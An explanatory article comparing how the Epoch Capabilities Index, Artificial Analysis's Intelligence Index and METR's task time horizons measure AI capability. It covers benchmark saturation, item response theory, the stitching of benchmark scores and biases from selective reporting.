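# Composite Indices of AI Capability Compared with Task Time Horizons

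## Benchmarks, latent ability and task length

Composite indices and task time horizons each express an AI model's general capability as a single number. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies use them to estimate how fast AI is improving, and many claims that progress has sped up or slowed down are based on one or the other.

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical model from educational testing. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), is a weighted average of selected benchmark scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon. Task length is measured by how long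 a skilled human takes to do the task, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

### Scores and saturation

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model passes. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a codebase and a description of a real software fault, and must write a patch that fixes it.

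A benchmark percentage means little without its scoring rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives SWE-bench Verified performance as close to 100% in 2025, but elsewhere gives the best model 76.8% in February 2026. The figures differ because the first is a percentage of a human baseline, while the second is the share of faults that the model repaired. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how few actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The range of meaningful scores can also be narrower than 0 to 100%. Blind guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling somewhere below 100%.

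A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a clear case in its results at that model's launch in September 2026. Terminal-Bench, in the right-hand column, consists of tasks that a model carries out through the command line.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
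| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |

All six models score within 3.4 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven of its 198 questions. On Terminal-Bench their scores span 39 points, and the model that ranks second on GPQA Diamond ranks last. Some of that spread must reflect the difference between answering science questions and operating a computer. But GPQA Diamond scores are so close to the maximum that they would barely differ even if one model were much more capable than another overall.

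Benchmarks saturate quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, above the 81.2% scored by human experts, and the best score in 2025 was 93%. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described as "clearly saturated" both GPQA Diamond and the general approach of using text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours. Harder tests have not delayed saturation for long. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in the hardest tier of Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of that tier.

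Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count how many benchmarks have saturated. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference that chance alone would typically produce. They used this ratio, R, to compute a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models are level and 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

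There are two reasons to be cautious about that count. First, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n questions, which makes chance differences look larger. When they used the actual number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. Second, the index can also be high when the best models all have similarly low scores. They call this stagnation, and a better generation of models may end it.

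They found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, though part of the effect of size is built into the index, which falls as the number of questions rises. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not reliably less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Neither were benchmarks with private questions, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated.

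Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that people use "saturation" for two different conditions. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score around 95% or higher. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete, because an exam is still good if a few students ace it. This is right if the purpose is to sort a whole field of models. But ceiling saturation is enough to make a benchmark obsolete for tracking the frontier, because the frontier consists of those two or three models.

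A single benchmark is poorly suited to long-run comparison because it can't distinguish between models that are all far too weak or all far too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, gives two examples. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. A chart of FrontierMath scores would therefore start flat, and a chart of WinoGrande scores goes flat, even while models are improving. Joining the two charts end to end does not help, because a ten-point gain represents a different amount of progress on each test, and the size of that difference can't be determined from the percentages alone.

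### The logistic curve

Examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because universities want to compare applicants who sat different papers in different years, some harder than others. Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) in the 1950s and 1960s, and it now underlies large admissions tests such as the GRE. IRT separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. It treats ability as latent, meaning that examiners cannot observe it directly and instead infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each question, or item, has a difficulty on the same scale as ability.

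The version that matters here has two parameters for each item:

P = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that the test-taker succeeds, C is the test-taker's ability, and D is the item's difficulty. The slope α, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how sharply P rises as C passes D. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

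Suppose a model has ability C = 3 and a task has difficulty D = 2, with a slope of 1. Then C − D = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and P = 1/1.37, or 73%. Other gaps and slopes give the following values of P.

| C − D | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

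In this formula, difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, whatever the slope. With a slope of 1 and an ability of 3, raising the difficulty from 2 to 4 lowers the chance from 73% to 27%. If the difficulty stays at 2 instead, raising the ability from 3 to 4, 5 and then 6 lifts the chance from 73% to 88%, 95% and 98%. Each one-unit step in ability adds less than the last (15 points, then 7, then 3). This is saturation, in which the AI model keeps improving but its score nearly stops rising.

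The slope determines how soon that happens. With α = 2, a rise of two units in ability takes a model from 12% to 88%. With α = 0.5, the same increase requires eight units. A steep test therefore separates models finely within a narrow band of ability and is useless outside it, while a shallow test covers a wider range but is worse at separating models of similar ability.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by convention for the ECI, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

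The model makes the strong assumptions that a single number captures a test-taker's ability and that, given that number, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Its two-parameter form also does not account for guessing. For four-option questions, psychometricians often add a third parameter that raises the bottom of the curve to about 25%. A test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time.

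### Item-level data and benchmark averages

In its original form, IRT uses item-level data, which record who passed and who failed each question. Much of the published evidence about AI models is coarser. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test with some 16,000 questions, developers typically report a single overall percentage. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single item, so P is the expected score on the whole benchmark, and D and α describe the benchmark. They did this because many benchmarks lack item-level results and they wanted to cover as wide a range of tasks and difficulties as possible.

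An average benchmark score hides which tasks a model passed. On a benchmark of two easy tasks and two hard ones, a model that passes only the easy tasks scores 50%, and so does a model that passes one easy task and one hard one. Item-level data would show that the first model's failures follow difficulty and the second model's do not, which is a reason to doubt that a single ability explains the second model's results.

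The slope for a single task describes how sharply that task separates strong models from weak ones, while the slope for a benchmark mostly describes how widely the difficulties of its tasks are spread. For example, suppose three tasks each have a slope of 2, with difficulties of −3, 0 and 3. A model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of passing the middle task, but it almost always passes the easy one and almost always fails the hard one, so its expected score across the three is 63%. A single curve centred on 0 would need a slope of only about 0.5 to give this model the same expected score.

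Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double the weight of its questions in the fit, even though no answers had changed. They regard a version that works on individual questions as a promising next step.

Researchers who run the tests themselves do not face this shortage. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models their own set of logic-proof tasks and could fit the two-parameter model to the individual answers. METR also records whether a model succeeded at each task, then fits a logistic curve to the results, using the time the task takes a human as a proxy for difficulty. The ECI and the time horizon therefore use the same kind of curve, but the ECI is fitted to average scores on benchmarks from many sources, while the time horizon is fitted to individual successes and failures on METR's tasks.

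### What users of these measures disagree about

Different summary numbers can rank different models first. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But in OpenAI's own launch table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2. This disagreement matters for choosing a model to buy, but three others matter more for judging the pace of AI.

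Ability scores and time horizons have both risen steeply. A forecaster needs to know whether they rise together and speed up at the same time, because an acceleration in only one measure could come from how that measure was built.

People also dispute whether ECI scores can be converted into time horizons. An ECI of 160 has no natural unit, whereas a manager or legislator can picture "tasks that take a person four hours". A reliable conversion would give the index a plain meaning and let analysts estimate horizons for models that METR never tested. However, the conversion may not hold for models other than those used to fit it.

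The last dispute is over which measure holds up better under saturation and revision. Both depend on finite sets of tasks, and stronger models eventually solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) already describes METR's time horizon as saturated. The usual remedy is to add harder tasks and estimate everything again, which can change the scores of models released years earlier and any trend fitted to them.

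## The case for stitching benchmarks into one ability score

Three researchers at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study, developed the method behind the ECI. They wanted to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, over a longer period than any one benchmark stays useful. Their method, called stitching, puts many benchmarks on one scale by using the scores of models tested on more than one of them.

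Stitching is appealing partly because it takes very little work. Developers, benchmark creators and Epoch AI itself had already produced more than a thousand scores, and Ho and colleagues only had to combine them. Other ways of ranking models need fresh data. Leaderboards based on Elo scores, the rating system from chess, need users to vote on which answers they prefer, and METR has to time skilled people on its tasks. The 38 benchmarks in the study also cover a wider range of subjects than METR's original tasks, which were mostly about software. They include general knowledge, mathematics, programming, video and creative writing.

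The method also assumes nothing about how capability relates to time, computing power or task length. Ho and colleagues gave the fitting procedure no release dates, so the steady rise in the best models' scores from 2023 onwards was a finding rather than an assumption. Because the method doesn't define ability in terms of computing power, they could also use it to study how much computing power it takes to reach a given ability.

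An ability score can also keep rising as long as someone supplies harder benchmarks, whereas a percentage score stops at 100.

In return, the researchers accept the simplification that a single number can sum up what a model can do, though they know this is false. Stitching was largely untested, and they wanted to see whether its simplest form would give informative results.

### Comparing two models that share no test

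A small example shows how the method works. Suppose there are three models and two tests, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50% | not taken |
| M2 | 73% | 27% |
| M3 | not taken | 50% |

M1 and M3 have no test in common, so their scores of 50% can't be compared directly. M2 took both tests, so its scores provide a link between them.

Run backwards, the logistic formula turns a score P into the gap between ability and difficulty: C − D = ln(P / (1 − P)). A score of 50% means a gap of 0, 73% a gap of about 1, and 27% a gap of about −1. Since the zero of the scale is arbitrary, let test A have difficulty 0. Then:

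1. M1 scores 50% on A, so its ability equals A's difficulty, and M1 = 0.
2. M2 scores 73% on A, so it is one unit above A, and M2 = 1.
3. M2 scores 27% on B, so B is one unit above M2, and B has difficulty 2.
4. M3 scores 50% on B, so its ability equals B's difficulty, and M3 = 2.

M3 is therefore two units more able than M1. The result also implies that M3 should score 88% on A and M1 should score 12% on B. Nobody has run those two tests, so running them would be a way to check the comparison.

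The positions of B and M3 depend on M2's scores. If M2 had been lucky on A and scored 78%, its ability would come out at 1.27, and B and M3 would both move up to 2.27, even though M3's own result was unchanged. The slopes matter just as much. If B had a slope of 0.5, M2's 27% would put B two units above it, and M3 would end up at 3. Stitching needs plenty of overlap between benchmarks because a single shared model's score on a new test fits many combinations of slope and difficulty. Two shared models of different ability are enough to estimate the slope, and more help to average out luck.

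### From 1,324 scores to 253 estimates

With real data the formula is the same, with a subscript m for the model and b for the benchmark:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its ability, except where the benchmark is far too hard (0%) or far too easy (100%). They expected smooth transitions between these three regimes, which gives the curve its S-shape. They also fitted a straight line cut off sharply at 0% and 100%, and it performed about equally well, so the results don't depend much on the exact shape of the curve.

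The dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It contained 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, so about four-fifths of the table was blank. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other results came from outside testers, who often gave different models different prompts and tools. To keep the overlap high, the researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They also left out systems built around a model specifically to do well on one benchmark, since their ability scores would have been misleading.

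The model has 255 unknowns: one ability for each model and one difficulty and one slope for each benchmark. Two are fixed by choice, which leaves 253 to estimate, with about five scores per unknown. The example above had four scores and four unknowns, so it could be solved exactly. Here no set of values reproduces every score, so the closest fit is found by least squares. The computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts each score, adds up the squared errors, and adjusts all the values together until the total stops falling, which takes a few seconds.

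They also used regularisation, which penalises large values. Without it, some estimates could grow without limit. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so if a model had perfect scores on every test, a higher ability estimate would always fit slightly better.

Ho and colleagues anchor the scale to WinoGrande, the common-sense test from 2019. They set its difficulty to 0, which fixes the zero of the scale, and its slope to 1, which fixes the unit. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Choosing a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates only a little.

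Ho and colleagues fitted benchmark averages instead of the individual answers used in textbook IRT, which let them cover a much wider range of difficulty than earlier applications of IRT to language models. One drawback is that an ordinary least-squares fit gives GPQA Diamond and MMLU scores the same weight, although GPQA Diamond has far fewer questions, so chance affects its scores much more.

### Why hard benchmarks separate strong models

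Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each definition depends on the other, so the procedure solves for abilities and difficulties together, like two equations with two unknowns. It finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, without anyone deciding in advance which benchmarks are hard.

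Benchmarks of different difficulty are informative about different models. The scores below come from data Epoch AI published in 2025, with ECI values as they stood then. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and FrontierMath contains much harder, research-style mathematics. A dash means the data contain no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
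|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the two Llama models by 53 percentage points, but after GPT-4, later models could improve on it by at most eight points. From o3 to GPT-5, scores rose by a twelfth on OTIS Mock AIME and nearly tripled on FrontierMath. Both Llama models would presumably score about zero on FrontierMath, so an easier benchmark would separate them better.

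The formula explains this pattern, because one extra unit of ability raises the expected score by about α × P × (1 − P), which is largest at P = 50% and shrinks towards both ends. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, so one more ECI point adds about five percentage points near a score of 50% and about one near 95%. A scoring error of two percentage points would shift an ability estimate based on this benchmark alone by about 0.4 ECI points near 50% and 2 points near 95%. A strong model's estimated ability therefore depends largely on tests where it scores around 50% and very little on easy tests.

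Older, easier benchmarks are still needed to connect strong models with weak ones. In the same 2025 data, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which puts them near a flat end of each curve, where scores change little with ability. These models alone would link the two tests poorly, so the index has to rely on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to connect them.

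The difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks is uncertain because almost every model scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests, and its estimates for them had the widest error bars.

### The public index

Epoch AI publishes the ECI independently of Google DeepMind and updates it as results come in. The index combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and adds older ones to widen the range of difficulty. It leaves out tests with Elo-style ratings because the curve only works with scores between 0 and 1.

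The public scale is anchored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) instead of WinoGrande. These models were about 0.84 units apart on the original study's scale, so one of the old units corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points. A score means nothing by itself, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but differences between scores are meant to be comparable across the scale, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

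The curves give such differences some content. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a much shallower slope. Epoch AI gives these expected scores:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
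| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, five points represent about four months of progress. Epoch AI has also related ECI points to METR's time horizons.

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly as the reasons. Least squares produces one best set of values, while the Bayesian method produces thousands of sets, each consistent with the data, in which better-fitting values appear more often.

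1. Epoch AI starts with loose prior assumptions. Before seeing the data, it treats every ability and difficulty within a very wide range as equally likely, and requires slopes to be positive.
2. It describes each score as the value predicted by the curve plus some noise. The amount of noise can differ from one benchmark to another, so that an erratic benchmark has less influence, and it shrinks as the expected score nears 0 or 100%.
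3. A sampling algorithm draws thousands of plausible combinations of abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels.
4. Epoch AI rescales every draw so that the two anchor models sit at exactly 130 and 150.
5. A model's ECI is the average of its values across the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The anchors have no intervals because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The probability that one model is more capable than another is estimated by the share of draws in which it scores higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking alone would hide the considerable uncertainty in the first comparison. Among models stronger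 than GPT-4, the change of method moved scores by only about one point on average.

The rule for inclusion also accounts for saturation. Under its present method, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of the model's normalised benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model whose only results were ten near-perfect scores would not qualify. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those close to 0 or 1.

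Those extreme scores raise a technical problem, because the distribution that Epoch AI uses for the noise can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1. Before fitting, Epoch AI therefore changes any score above 0.999 to 0.999 and any below 0.001 to 0.001. On a curve with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above and 99.99% puts it 9.2 units above, so the choice of cut-off determines how much ability a perfect score implies. Tim H (2026) raised this objection days after the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The cut-off matters most for the strongest models, because they have the most scores of 100%.

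Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so they can shift as new results arrive.

A record score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work or hold down a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that by then topped the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This doesn't contradict the index, which ranks models against each other and doesn't show where a competent human would score.

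### How well one number predicts the scores

The curve predicts a model's benchmark scores from its single ability score, and it does so fairly well for most benchmarks with many scores. This suggests that one number can sum up much of a model's ability. Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the benchmark's average for every model. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

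These figures somewhat overstate how well the method predicts scores, because the researchers used the same scores to fit the curves. Cross-validation is a harder test, because it hides some of the scores and predicts them from the rest. In that test, the S-curve had an R² of 0.86 across all benchmarks combined. Part of that R² reflects differences in difficulty that any sensible method would predict, such as models doing better on GSM8K than on FrontierMath. Still, the result shows that the method can estimate missing scores, which stitching requires. The errors are not all random, since some developers' models do consistently better on certain kinds of task than their overall ability would suggest.

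The researchers also checked how much their estimate of the rise in ability depends on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped a random part of the collection, repeated the fit and recalculated how fast ability was rising, and did this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the overall rise doesn't depend on a handful of tests, although its exact pace is uncertain by about a fifth either way. This check can't detect a bias that all the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are less messy than real work.

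### Selected and optimised scores

Many of the scores come from the companies that built the models, and those companies have an interest in looking good. A company can publish only its best results, or train a model to do well on particular tests without making it better at much else.

Selective reporting can bias a stitched index because Epoch AI leaves a missing score blank instead of counting it as zero. A company can therefore withhold a bad result without lowering its model's ability score, which is then estimated from the more favorable results. Epoch AI concedes in its FAQ that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, but says it also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, both of which report results whether they are good or bad. This is a sound but partial answer. It works best for prominent models, which outsiders test often,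 and helps less with old benchmarks that nobody runs any more, for which Epoch AI took scores from developers' reports.

Independent testing does not solve the problem of optimisation, because a model trained for a test will do well on it whoever runs it. If every developer trains equally hard for a benchmark, the index is not distorted, because all the scores rise, the benchmark is rated as easier, and the models keep their relative positions. Optimisation distorts the index when some models gain more than others. For instance, the index will exaggerate progress if newer models are more heavily optimised than older ones.

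Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published its own model's score on it. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, and used nine optimised-for benchmarks and ten others. They then estimated the models' abilities separately from each group, repeating this with different anchor benchmarks. The estimates were 0.12 units higher for the optimised-for group, which is about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

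To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups. 22% of these divisions produced a gap at least as large, so the observed gap is not statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. The classification is also rough, because a company may publish scores on benchmarks it didn't train for and train for benchmarks it never mentions. An average over all models also can't rule out large gains for a few of them.

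Epoch AI now accepts that the problem probably affects some models more than others. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the ECI overstates the ability of those models and understates how far they trail the best proprietary ones.

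## The case for a weighted average of selected tests

The Intelligence Index largely avoids selective reporting because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself instead of collecting developers' scores. The index is the sum of each score multiplied by a published weight, so there are no abilities, difficulties or slopes to estimate. Artificial Analysis claims in its methodology that no other existing metric is more useful for comparing language models overall.

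### Nine tests under one protocol

Version 5.0.1 of the index has four categories, each worth 25%, and nine tests. Nearly all the testing is in English and text-based.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks × attempts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for simulated business projects | 91 × 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business apps | 657 × 1 | 5% |
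| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 × 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real open-source software | 132 × 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works through the command line | 66 × 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research workflows | 70 × 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% |
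| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) and avoids inventing them (5%) | 3,000 × 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 1,000 × 1 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same style of prompt, without worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. When it repeats a test, it averages the results of all attempts. Several tests are scored strictly. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks one of a task's safeguards scores zero for that task, and on GDP.pdf, an answer must meet every criterion to count.

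Part of AA-Briefcase's grading compares two models' work, which produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Elo ratings can shift when new competitors join, so the company keeps using the rating each model had when it was added to the index. The judges are language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Artificial Analysis combines to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family.

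When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. A day later, Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place.

Gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret because some of the tests are small. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. If those tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error would be up to 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index after weighting. That is almost as large as Opus's lead over Astra, and it comes from just one of the nine tests. The lead is somewhat more certain than this suggests, since both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard.

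Anyone with the component scores can check the arithmetic. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Raschka notes that small differences can arise from rounding, or because the index uses a frozen Elo rating and the published one later changes.

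Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning them. Users can check how Artificial Analysis combines the scores, but they have to trust it for many of the scores.

### Ten points on two different tests

An invented example shows how averaging differs from the response models behind the ECI. Suppose an index weights two tests equally, and a model scores 80% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Two companies then improve on this model, with model X gaining ten points on the easy test and model Y gaining ten points on the hard one. The last two columns give the gain in ability, estimated with the least-squares method of Ho and colleagues while keeping the tests' difficulties and slopes fixed.

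| | Easy test | Hard test | Average | Ability gain, both slopes 1 | Ability gain, hard test's slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 50% | 65% | – | – |
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Model Y | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.31 | 0.19 |

X and Y have made the same progress as measured by the average. Under the response model, Y has made almost twice as much progress as X when both slopes are 1, and about three times as much when the hard test has a slope of 2.

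This happens because the fit has to explain both scores with a single ability. Taken alone, X's rise from 80% to 90% on the easy test implies a gain of 0.81 units. That gain should also have raised its hard-test score from 50% to 69%, but the score stayed at 50%, so the fit treats most of X's improvement as noise. Y's rise from 50% to 60% on the hard test implies a gain of 0.41 units, which should have raised its easy-test score from 80% to 86%. This discrepancy is smaller, so the fit discounts Y's gain less. A steeper slope on the hard test would make X's unchanged score stronger evidence that its ability barely rose.

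The size of the difference depends on how the model is fitted. X and Y get the same score if the two tests have equal slopes and the same number of tasks, and the fit treats each task as a pass or a failure, because then only the total number of passes matters. If the slopes differ, passes on the test with the steeper slope count for more.

Whether X should get the smaller gain depends on what the user wants to know. If the easy test consists of bookkeeping and a company needs bookkeeping done, X's ten points are useful even if the model improved at nothing else. For a researcher who wants to know whether models are improving in general, a gain on only one test is weaker evidence than a gain that other tests confirm.

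### What averaging does to a trend

A weighted average of percentages can't exceed 100%, so it saturates just as a single benchmark does. If both slopes were 1 and the starting model in the example gained ability one unit at a time, its average would rise from 65% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%.

Version 5 is still some way from saturation. At its launch, the best scores on the tests that report a simple percentage ranged from 33% on GDP.pdf to 78% on AutomationBench-AA. But individual tests can saturate much sooner than the whole index. A saturated test adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's total, so it does little to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in September for this reason. Replacing easy tests with harder ones restores the differences between models, but it also lowers their totals, so new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the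 company re-scores older models too. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, switched to the ECI in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5, and the index could no longer show progress since 2023.

The weights, which are a matter of judgement, also affect any trend. Mistral Large 4 would score 30.9 instead of 26.0 if knowledge work counted for half the index and the other categories for a sixth each, and 21.7 if science counted for half instead. Progress would look faster if the categories that were improving most counted for more.

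The ECI partly shares this problem. Its fit determines how much each benchmark influences a model's score, but that influence still depends on which benchmarks people have built and how many cover the same subject. The Intelligence Index at least has explicit weights, so a user who thinks coding should count for more can change them and recalculate.

Artificial Analysis makes the best-known weighted average, the Intelligence Index, but now uses its own response model, the Progress Index, for long-run comparisons. It launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 and describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that users can compare models released years apart. On its trends page, the company uses the Progress Index to show how fast AI is improving and the Intelligence Index to compare the leading models of each company and country.

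### A basket of tests for buyers

The best defence of the Intelligence Index is that it suits people choosing among current models. It works like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a chosen basket of goods whether or not the prices of bread and petrol have a common cause. An average of coding and physics scores can likewise be useful to a buyer even if no single ability explains both.

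Buyers also have less reason to worry about the ceiling or breaks in the trend, because they compare models on the same version of the index. They need a set of tests that still separates current models, as VentureBeat pointed out when the company overhauled the index.

Adding a new model doesn't change the scores of existing ones, either, as it can in the ECI.

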